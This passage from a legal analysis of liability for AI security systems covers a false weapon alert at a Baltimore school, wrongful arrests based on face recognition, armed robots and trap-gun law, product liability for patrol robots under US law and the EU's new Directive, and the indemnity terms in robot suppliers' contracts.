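| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police reviewed it and canceled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
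| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The complaint alleges that officers drew their guns, ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. By then, 17 minutes had passed since the cancellation.

Human review therefore failed once, at Omnilert, and then worked within two minutes, but the people who acted did not know the alert had been cancelled. In November 2025, The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings of an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message, and the principal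 noticed it only after talking to police.

The inspector general also found that the student's hand movement and the angle of the object, rather than the bag itself, had set off the alert, and that the software "did not show any bias" because it does not consider race or gender. But software can make more mistakes about one group than another without using race as an input, as the British face recognition tests showed. Checking for this requires comparing false alarm rates between groups.

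The four students sued on November 17, 2026, in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students want compensatory and punitive damages, and an order barring the county from using the software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

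*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems overstated, because the district's stated protocol gave the decision to its safety office and sent principals alerts only for awareness. The students have a better argument that the district failed to teach people the protocol. The district told investigators that principals had received training in person, but it had no attendance logs to prove it. A guard company facing a similar claim would want attendance records for its own training.

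The complaint's figure of more than 99% false positives also needs careful interpretation. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district required a call to police. If both figures cover the same detections, fewer than one in 2,500 required such a call. Not all the others were errors, since some involved replica weapons or objects worth checking. But a principal who knew these figures would have had good reason to ask the safety office before calling anyone.

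Omnilert's best defense is probably causation. It can argue that the district had canceled the alert and that the principal's call was a new and independent mistake. The students can answer that the company's own reviewers forwarded a bad image, and that a notification system should be designed for users who open old alerts on their phones.

The officers will say that a report of someone with a weapon at a school justified a stop. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police can stop someone because of another department's bulletin, but only if the officers who issued it had reasonable suspicion. At Kenwood, the report began with an alert that a police facilitator had helped cancel, so the students can argue that nobody had valid grounds. Allen's friends can also cite *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), under which standing near a suspect is not enough to justify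 a search.

Omnilert faces the opposite complaint in Tennessee, where a student wounded in the Antioch High School shooting in Nashville sued in May 2026 because the software had missed the gun. A higher detection threshold would have made the Kenwood alert less likely but the Nashville failure more likely. Courts that judge each threshold only by the incident before them could find the company careless in both cases.

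Most of this also applies to mobile robots. A robot's console also sends clips to phones, and a clip or screenshot does not change when someone cancels the alert. The simplest fix is to show the alert's current status on the image and have the dispatcher check that status before sending anyone.

Unlike a fixed camera, a robot can move and look again. If it could have checked the object from a second angle in ten seconds, a claimant may argue that reasonable care required that check. But a moving robot has to estimate its own position, and people walk about, so a guard who arrives two minutes later may stop the wrong person even when the original detection was right.

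### Standards for handling a face match

Two American settlements describe in detail how to handle face matches. The first involves Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sued the company and announced the settlement in December 2023.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid built a watchlist from tens of thousands of images, many of them poor ones from security cameras and employees' phones. The software produced thousands of false matches, sometimes with people listed for incidents thousands of miles away. Employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave, called the police, and accused some of them in front of friends or family. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had never tested the software's accuracy, kept bad images off the list, tracked false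 matches or trained its staff properly. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The order banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, any later system would need a monitoring program, written notice to people on the watchlist, a complaint procedure and a five-year limit on keeping biometric data. Rite Aid would also have to tell people when it took action against them because of a match. Without similar notice, the man detained in the garage might never learn why the guard picked him.

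The order binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025, and private individuals cannot sue under the statute the FTC used. The order is useful in practice as evidence, because an expert can show jurors the list of alleged failures and ask which of them the guard company avoided.

The second settlement came from Detroit. In 2018 a thief took watches from a Shinola store, and police requested a search of state photographs using a blurry still from the store's video. The search returned Robert Williams's expired driver's license picture as a possible match. Detectives put his photograph in a lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor who had not been at the store and had only watched the same video. In January 2020 they arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* also says that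 the warrant application left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak the identification was.

Detroit settled in June 2024 and paid $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent and reliable evidence before holding such a lineup. ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* adds that the federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, which would be until mid-2028.

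The lineup rule is the most useful part for a guard company. A guard who looks from the robot's screen to the man's face and decides they match has only repeated the software's comparison.

Such arrests have continued. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes a Tennessee woman who spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota and is suing for $10 million. According to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026), her complaint alleges that police treated a face recognition match as probable cause without any other evidence.

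The case most like the garage is that of Jason Killinger, whom police in Reno, Nevada, arrested after a facial recognition match by the Peppermill casino. The Innocence Project and the ACLU began supporting him in September 2026 (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*). Officers who rely on a company's match usually know even less about the software than officers who run their own search.

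The most important recent ruling is *Osorio v. Kilmer*, from a federal court in Kentucky. In 2024, a detective arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

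The ruling is preliminary and binds no other court, and the detective denies wrongdoing. But the ruling is consistent with the fact that when suspects are rare, most matches can be wrong even if the software's error rate is low. A guard making a citizen's arrest is not subject to the Fourth Amendment, but a judge deciding whether the guard had "reasonable cause" would probably find the court's reasoning persuasive.

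### When a guard company acts for the state

Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, lets people sue anyone who violates their federal rights while acting "under color of" state law. Police officers on duty act under color of state law, but a private guard usually doesn't, even if he calls the police and asks them to arrest someone. Claimants often want to sue the company under the statute because a winner can recover attorney's fees, which may exceed the damages for a 40-minute detention.

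The company may be acting under color of state law if the state gave its guards police powers or worked jointly with them. In *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), the Supreme Court treated an amusement park's guard as acting for the state because the sheriff had deputized him. In *Tsao v. Desert Palace* (2012), which is closer to a modern security operation, the Ninth Circuit held that Caesars Palace in Las Vegas had acted under color of state law when its guards detained a gambler and cited her for trespassing. The guards were part of a program in which local police trained casino guards and let them issue citations.

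No reported decision seems to apply these tests to a security robot. Live police access to a robot's cameras, as in DeKalb County, probably doesn't satisfy them, since watching a feed is not the same as detaining someone. The claim would be much stronger if police supplied the watchlist and had agreed with the company that guards would hold anyone the robot matched to it.

Even then, most federal appeals courts hold the company liable for its guard's conduct only with proof that the company's own policy or custom caused the violation. Written orders to "detain on match" would supply that proof.

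Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. It doesn't protect cities or apply to ordinary state-law claims, though many states have their own immunities. In *Osorio*, the detective argued that the law was not clear enough, but the judge rejected that defense for now.

Private guards may not get qualified immunity, the main defense available to police. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied it to guards at a privately run prison, partly because competition and insurance already gave their employer reasons to keep them from being too timid or too aggressive. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court allowed immunity for a lawyer whom a city had hired to help with an internal investigation. A commercial guard company working with little police supervision seems closer to the prison, so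 it could take on the constitutional duties of police without qualified immunity.

### The man held for 40 minutes

The detained man's best claim is for false imprisonment against the guard and the guard company. The assault was probably a felony and somebody certainly committed it, so the dispute would be about whether the guard had reasonable cause to suspect this man.

The match alone is a weak basis for holding the man. The guard's position improves if he compared the native video with the man's height and clothes, asked the man when he had arrived, and called the police at once. It gets worse if he held the man just because the system reported a match, then waited for instructions. In California, section 1714.46 also bars the company from arguing in its defense that the AI picked the man out on its own.

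The length of the detention may decide the case. If the robot had logged his license plate when he drove in after the assault, a guard who could see the log could have cleared him in perhaps five minutes. A jury could excuse those five minutes and still find the other 35 unlawful. It would not have to reduce the $80,000 in proportion, because most of the harm may come from being handcuffed or accused in front of other people.

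A negligence claim could add other defendants. The man might show that the maker had never tested its software in poor light, or that the owner had filled the watchlist with low-quality photographs, as Rite Aid allegedly did. He could claim malicious prosecution only if prosecutors charged him and the case ended in his favor. A defamation claim would depend on what the guard said and who heard it.

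### Force by machine

A guard who detains someone lawfully may use reasonable force to do it. The law is much stricter about leaving force to a device. In 1967, Marvin Katko broke into an unoccupied Iowa farmhouse to steal old bottles and jars. The owners had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door, and it badly injured his leg. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld his award of $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages.

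The court relied on the rule that an owner may not do through a machine what he could not lawfully do in person. Nobody may use deadly force merely to protect property. California's Supreme Court went further in *People v. Ceballos* (1974), upholding the criminal conviction of a man who had set a pistol to fire at anyone who opened his garage door. The pistol shot a 16-year-old in the face. The court described such devices as "without mercy or discretion".

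Unlike a trap gun, an armed robot could use software to tell some people from others. That weakens the court's point about discretion, but the rule about property would still apply, so the robot could not lawfully shoot someone for stealing a car even if it recognized car thieves perfectly.

In *Private Security Robots, Artificial Intelligence, and Deadly Force* (2017), Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argued that, before companies start arming private robots, lawmakers should consider whether the robots should ever use deadly force, since the law regulates private security much more lightly than the police.

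The trap-gun cases cover theft and trespass, but not a gunman firing at shoppers. A guard could lawfully shoot him, and under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the owner of a device may have the same privilege if the danger is real. The law gives no comparable guidance on what level of confidence a robot's software would need before using force.

Another reply comes from the debate about military robots. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued that a machine with no life to protect can hold its fire where a frightened person would shoot. This is a fair point about restraint, but it also means that a robot could never justify force as self-defense, only as defense of somebody else. Waiting is also of little use when software is wrong with high confidence, as the Kenwood software was at 90%.

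Many people would accept robots that use force as long as a human controls them. Police in Dallas kept a human in control in 2016 when, with their chief's approval, they used a remotely driven robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had murdered five officers. In 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill with a senior officer's approval, then reversed themselves a week later after protests. Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged the same year not to arm their general-purpose robots. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 went further and proposed a ban on arming robots, with exceptions for the military and bomb squads.

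Since 2018, federal law has prohibited flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes it. No comparable federal statute appears to cover a ground robot in a private garage, and the FAA does not regulate flights inside buildings.

The products closest to using force are drones for schools. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser-armed drone after the 2022 shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and paused the project within days, when most of its ethics board resigned. Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company, keeps drones inside schools. They can distract a gunman with sirens and lights, hit him with pepper gel or fly into him. Florida lawmakers set aside money in 2025 to try them. Remote pilots decide whether to strike, so a court could judge them much as it would a guard at the scene. A pilot might have only seconds to tell a gunman from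 a student holding a phone, using only a camera feed.

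## Liability of the maker for a defective robot

The assault victim in the garage case can sue the robot's maker without proving that anyone was careless. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the physical harm the defect causes. A few states, including Virginia and North Carolina, never adopted that rule, so a claimant there must prove negligence or breach of warranty. No reported American judgment seems to apply product liability to a security robot. The nearest cases concern a smoke detector, a school bus and a car that was partly driving itself.

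The detained man can recover little under strict product liability, because it generally covers injury and property damage, and his loss was mostly distress.

### Three kinds of defect

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which many courts follow, divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have done so. For design and warning defects, omitting the alternative design, instructions or warnings must also have made the product not reasonably safe. Design and warning claims are therefore closer to negligence than the phrase "strict liability" suggests.

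| Defect | What the victim could allege | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | This robot's camera was out of focus, which lowered the score | Scores from another robot of the same model, repair history |
| Design | Every robot of this model ignores a man who lies still for five minutes at a score of 0.62 | Tests of a different threshold or an added sensor |
| Warning | The maker knew that scores drop in poor light and did not tell the guard company | Test results, the manual, bug reports |

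An engineer can often tell a manufacturing defect from a design defect by restaging the incident with a second robot that runs the same software version. Suppose the first robot scored a man on the floor at 0.62. If the second scores him at 0.81, the first probably had a fault. If the second also scores him at 0.62, the first worked as its maker intended, and the victim has to argue that the design was defective. A bug in every copy of the software is usually a design defect as well.

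The warning claim is difficult because the victim never saw the manual. He has to show that a better warning would have led the guard company to lower the threshold. Many states help him by presuming that people follow adequate warnings, but the maker can rebut this with an email showing that the guard company already knew about the low scores and did not change the setting.

The maker will also argue that an attacker hurt the man and the robot never touched him. In *Laaperi v. Sears, Roebuck* (1986), three boys died in a house fire after a short circuit cut the power to their smoke detector. A federal appeals court upheld the jury's finding that Sears and the manufacturer should have warned that an electrical fire could disable the detector, even though the detector had not started the fire. A robot sold to notice people in trouble is a similar product.

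Even so, the victim can recover only for what the five-minute delay added to his injuries. Under the *Restatement*, if a defect made an injury worse and nobody can separate the extra harm from the rest, the maker is liable for the whole injury. Courts developed that rule for car crashes, and it is uncertain whether they would extend it to a late alert.

### Testing an alternative design

Many states expect a person claiming a design defect to prove that a safer alternative design existed, and Texas requires it by statute. For the garage robot, the two obvious alternatives are a lower alert threshold and a second sensor. Suppose an expert tests three versions of the robot on 40 staged falls and on recordings of ordinary nights. The results below are invented, and each false alert again costs $15 in guard time.

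| Design | Falls reported within a minute | False alerts a night | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only, threshold 0.70 (as supplied) | 28 of 40 | 2 | None |
| Camera only, threshold 0.60 | 35 of 40 | 6 | $21,900 |
| Threshold 0.60, if a thermal camera also finds a warm body on the floor | 34 of 40 | 3 | $6,975, including $1,500 for the camera |

In the negligence calculation, the lower threshold saved an expected $30,000 a year. The thermal design catches six of the seven extra falls, so it would save about $25,700 a year for less than a third of the cost. If the yearly chance of a serious loss is 3% instead of 5%, the lower threshold costs more than it saves, but the thermal design still saves about $15,400 a year, which is more than it costs. The victim's lawyer should therefore present the thermal design first.

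The expert also has to show that the alternative design was practical when the maker supplied the robot. That is easier if a competitor already used it or if, as with the K5, the robot already carries a thermal camera and needed only different software. The maker will look for new dangers that the alternative creates, such as failing to detect a man lying beside a hot engine. The best test replays the actual sensor data from 22:14, which is another reason to save it before the robot overwrites it.

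California is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the victim shows that the design caused his injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A claimant can also win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, though *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits that test to matters within everyday experience. Jurors probably have a view on whether a patrol robot should notice a man on the floor, but everyday experience gives them no basis for judging whether 0.70 is a sensible threshold.

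The maker's next update may lower the default to 0.60. In federal court, Rule 407 bars the victim from using that change to prove a defect. California's state courts allow such evidence in strict liability cases, so the choice of court can matter a great deal for a product that is updated every two weeks.

### Software and rented robots as products

A 420-pound robot is plainly a product, and renting it out does not change that. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to injured bystanders in 1976 and to companies in the business of leasing products in 1994. California had done both by 1970. Keeping ownership of its robots therefore does little to protect Knightscope from strict liability. A guard company that leases robots to clients may also be strictly liable, but one that uses a robot in its own patrol service probably isn't, because strict liability does not normally cover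 services.

Whether software counts as a product matters most when a separate company supplies it, for example a face-matching program that runs in the cloud. The best-known recent ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to a chatbot character. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

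The judge refused to dismiss the product claims. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its defects, such as failing to check users' ages, and not from its ideas or expressions. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged that Lyft's app had distracted the driver, and a Florida trial court held that the app was a product.

*Garcia* is a trial court's ruling from an early stage of the case, when the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed it. The law firm's title therefore slightly overstates the law, and the judge wrote in the order that courts are split on whether virtual platforms are products.

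A robot that hits someone causes harm by moving, so the injured bystander doesn't need to rely on *Garcia*. The cloud company behind a false face match might use the other half of the *Garcia* ruling to argue that a match is only information. The claimant could respond by citing *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), in which a federal appeals court treated an aviation chart as a product. A guard uses a match as a tool, much as a pilot uses a chart.

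A later case about a physical machine is a better guide. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida. A Model S with Autopilot switched on had killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car. The driver was reaching for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator, but the jury still accepted the design and warning claims. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

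### Updates, settings and misuse

American law traditionally judges a product by its condition when it left the maker's control. This test is harder to apply to a rented robot that the maker continues to update. The victim could argue that each update is a new supply of the product, but courts have not settled the question. Under the *Restatement*, a seller may have to warn about dangers it discovers after the sale, but it has no general duty to recall or improve what it has sold. A claim over a defective update is therefore stronger than a claim that the maker should have sent a better one.

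The maker's best defense may be that the guard company chose the setting. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a reversing school bus hit a driver in a bus yard. The bus company had declined an optional reversing alarm because it worried about the noise. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for leaving the choice to the buyer. This defense applies only if the buyer knows the product and the option well and can weigh the risks of its own use, and the product is reasonably safe without the option in some normal uses.

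*Scarangella* would help the garage robot's maker if the maker had offered both thresholds and explained their error rates, and the guard company had then chosen 0.70 to avoid false alarms. The case would help much less if 0.70 was the factory default and nobody had told the guard company how many falls the robot missed at that setting. The threshold history should show which of these happened.

Misuse protects the maker only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A maker can foresee that guards will ignore a robot after a week of false alarms and that children will run at it. The defense is stronger if a guard taped over a camera. California bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but makers can still argue misuse.

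### Sales claims as evidence

Jurors learn from advertising what the maker led people to expect. Those claims can be compared with the product's performance, as in the case of Evolv Technologies, which makes walk-through weapon scanners. Its Express model was in more than 800 American schools when the FTC sued in November 2024. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labor costs by 70%.

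In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, which, according to the agency, led to "a 50% false alarm rate". The episode supports a claimant who says that the advertising hid a trade-off, but the garage robot's maker could also use it as evidence that false alarms increase when a customer raises a detector's sensitivity.

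Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) forbids claims about detection or false alarms unless the company has competent and reliable evidence for them. Some school customers gained the right to cancel their contracts. For ten years, Evolv must also record complaints and save a copy of each different advertisement, both of which a claimant's lawyer would want. It must keep each record for five years.

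A jury may never hear about the settlement, because Federal Rule of Evidence 408 restricts the use of settlements to prove a disputed claim, but it can see the advertisements. A specific factual promise can create an express warranty, although states differ on whether someone other than the customer can enforce it. Knightscope's promise that every AI decision will be "logged, timestamped, exportable" is specific enough to test, while "one accountable entity" is closer to ordinary sales talk. Claims about detection would also support a plaintiff's case under California's consumer expectations test, and a failure-to-warn claim if the maker's own tests contradicted them.

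### What safety standards prove

No widely used standard appears to be specific to patrol robots. ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, covers mobile machines that work near people. Its 2014 edition excludes robots for military or "public force" use, which could exclude a K5 used by police but not one used by a mall. UL 3300 is a North American standard for service robots. Makers of warehouse robots use R15.08, which assumes that the people nearby are trained workers rather than shoppers and small children.

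These standards mainly address hazards such as collisions, batteries and failed brakes. They are more useful to the bystander's expert than to the victim's, because a certificate for safe stopping distances doesn't show whether the robot detects a man on the floor.

Under the *Restatement*, a product that violates a mandatory safety rule is defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. Compliance counts in the maker's favor, but a court can still find the product defective. Voluntary standards carry less weight, and some courts exclude evidence about them. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a ruling that kept jurors from hearing that a scaffold met industry standards. A certificate showing that a robot meets a standard will therefore probably help its maker in most states, but not enough to win the case by itself.

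### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A robot supplied before then stays under the old rules even if it hurts someone in 2028, so lawyers first need to know its delivery date.

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, which settles a question that *Garcia* only partly answered. A digital service that the robot needs in order to work, such as remote detection, counts as a component if the maker controls it. The recitals published by the Council of the European Union add that a product can be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection, as can happen in an underground garage.

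A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, any ability of the product to keep learning and, for a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", any failure to prevent it. The recitals give a smoke alarm as the example. That wording suits the garage victim's claim better than anything in the American tests, although the maker can reply that a patrol robot has other purposes and that no detector catches everything.

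The victim can sue the robot's manufacturer and the manufacturer of a defective component, including its software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as Knightscope is, he can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. If there is neither, he can sue a company that handled the robot's warehousing and shipping. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name a responsible company or its own supplier within a month of a request. A German guard company that buys robots directly from California may itself be the importer. A company that substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control and then puts it back into use also counts as a manufacturer, but changing a threshold within the range the maker planned for probably isn't a substantial modification.

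The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and causation. The Directive helps him in four ways:

- If he presents enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
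- Once he has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. It is also not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after it supplied the robot, that legal requirements caused the defect, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The first defense fails if the cause was software, a missing safety update or a related service under the maker's control. A maker that updates its robot every two weeks therefore loses most of that defense. A contract cannot limit what the maker owes an injured person.

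### Where the new rules are in force

A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished theirs by late summer. It reported no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). As of December 4, Austria had finished consulting on a draft but had no government bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

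Delay in implementing the Directive matters because a claimant normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A victim in Madrid would have to rely on existing Spanish law, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows. The victim might then claim against Spain for missing the deadline. The Directive does not bind England, which still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That Act covers goods and electricity, so it applies to a robot but may not apply to software sold separately.

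In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped people suing companies that use AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the directive's return in October 2026, while a leading center-right member said the AI Act was enough. Without it, a claim that the guard company carelessly chose 0.70 depends on ordinary national negligence law. The new product rules also mostly exclude the detained man's harms, because they cover psychological harm only if it is medically recognized and do not compensate a privacy violation by itself.

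### The garage claim under both systems

The table assumes that the robot reached the European market after the new rules began and that the country has adopted them.

| Issue | Typical American state | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | Victim proves it, usually with an expert and an alternative design | Victim proves it unless a presumption applies |
| Causation | Victim proves it is more likely than not | Court presumes it if the harm is typical of the defect |
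| Maker's records | Broad discovery, with sanctions for wrongly losing data | Narrower disclosure, but refusal leads to a presumption of defect |
| Attacker's share of fault | Can reduce what the maker pays | Does not reduce what the maker pays |

The burden of proof differs less between Europe and the United States than it appears to. Courts in many European countries normally demand a high degree of probability, so a rule that accepts "likely" brings claimants there closer to the American standard. The presumption about withheld evidence helps European claimants more. If the maker has the scores from 22:14 and refuses to produce them, a European court must presume a defect. If the maker deleted them under its normal schedule, it will argue that they were no longer at its disposal, and courts will have to decide whether that defeats the presumption.

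The bystander has an easier case in Europe than in the United States. A robot that knocks over a pedestrian during an ordinary patrol looks like an obvious malfunction, and a broken wrist is a typical result of that kind of defect. A European court would therefore presume that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The maker would have to rebut both presumptions, perhaps with a log showing that the robot had stopped and the bystander backed into it. An American court may let jurors infer a defect from such an accident, but the jurors don't have to.

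For the assault victim, the rules on how much the maker owes may matter more than the rules on proof. If damages are $600,000 and the maker bears 15% of the fault, it would owe $90,000 in an American state where each defendant pays only its own share. Under the Directive, the attacker's conduct does not reduce the award, so the maker could owe the full $600,000 if the late alert contributed to the whole injury. The maker could then try to recover part of that from others.

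### Bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. The main proposal on product liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the Senate in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken express warranties. A company that uses an AI system could also be liable if it substantially modified or misused the system.

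Congress does not appear to have passed the AI LEAD Act by early December 2026, and the bill will lapse when the session ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The Act would change little for someone hit by a robot, because state law already treats the robot as a product. It would matter more to someone suing the separate company that supplied the robot's detection software. Lawmakers proposed other AI safeguards over the summer and early fall, according to Law360's *Product Liability's Regulatory & Legislative Recap So Far*.

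## How contracts and insurance decide who pays

If the guard company in the garage case loses in court, it will try to recover the cost, possibly from the maker or the owner under a contract, or from an insurer under a policy. Its lawyers should read the contracts first, because some suppliers make an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, conditional on prompt notice.

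### Four published contracts

Four companies that supply security robots have published standard terms: Knightscope's rental agreement (undated), Allied Universal's *Robot Machine-as-a-Service (RMaaS) Terms* (2019), Cobalt AI's *Customer Terms of Service* (2024) and Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025). Allied Universal is a guard company that rents out other firms' robots. Any of the four may have newer terms, and a signed order can override the standard ones.

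| Supplier and date | Who covers an outsider's injury claim | Cap on the supplier's indemnity | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knightscope, undated | Each side, for injuries it directly causes | None | No clause |
| Allied Universal, November 12, 2019 | The client, with a narrow exception | Not applicable, as it gives no indemnity for injuries | Client must carry liability and cyber cover |
| Cobalt AI, May 9, 2024 | Each side, for its own breach of contract or gross negligence | Apparently none | Cobalt carries $5 million each of general, professional and cyber cover |
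| Boston Dynamics, December 11, 2025 | The supplier if a defect alone caused the injury, otherwise usually the client | Twelve months' payments | Client must carry liability and property cover |

Knightscope's seemingly even-handed indemnity covers injuries "directly caused" by a party "or its personnel" but doesn't mention the robot. If a K5 robot hit someone on a client's premises, each side could argue that the other had directly caused the injury. The wording is even harder to apply to an attack in which the robot's alert came late, because the attacker directly caused the victim's injuries.

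Allied Universal's terms put most of the risk on the client, who must indemnify both the guard company and the robot's maker. The only exception is for losses due "solely" to Allied Universal's willful misconduct or gross negligence. A client could therefore have to pay for losses caused by the guard company's ordinary negligence.

Cobalt doesn't list ordinary carelessness among the things it will pay for, but it does list breach of contract. It also promises to work with "commercially reasonable care", so a client could argue that an operator who carelessly dismissed an alert breached the contract. The contract caps most claims at $1 million and exempts the indemnities "set forth in Section 10", but they are in Section 11, which looks like a numbering mistake. A judge would probably read the clause as the parties must have meant it, though correcting the number before signing would be cheaper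 than going to court.

Boston Dynamics makes the narrowest promise. It pays for an injury only to the extent that defects "exclusively" caused it, and it defines defects as substantial faults in material and workmanship, which probably excludes a badly chosen alert threshold. Customers also agree not to use Spot "intentionally to harm or intimidate any person". A guard company that uses Spot to frighten off a trespasser may be breaking its lease. If so, it would lose the protection of a clause that bars claims for indirect and punitive damages.

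Two of the suppliers also disclaim responsibility for crime. Allied Universal doesn't promise that the robot will prevent injuries from burglary or robbery. Cobalt's clients acknowledge that the company is not an insurer and that its fees reflect the cost of the service, not the value of the people or property on the site. Alarm companies have long used similar clauses. Knightscope has only a general disclaimer that the service may contain errors.

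### Why these terms don't bind an injured stranger

A contract binds only the parties that agree to it. The Boston Dynamics lease provides that neither side is liable to "any third party" for indirect damages, but the bystander in the garage never signed it and can still claim the full $120,000. The companies argue afterward over who reimburses whom. If the company that gave the indemnity is bankrupt, the company that lost in court still owes the bystander the money.

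Courts limit these clauses even between the parties to the contract. In Texas, a contract can make one company pay for another's negligence only if it does so expressly. Allied Universal's indemnity mentions gross negligence but not ordinary negligence, so a client would have a good argument against paying if Texas law applied.

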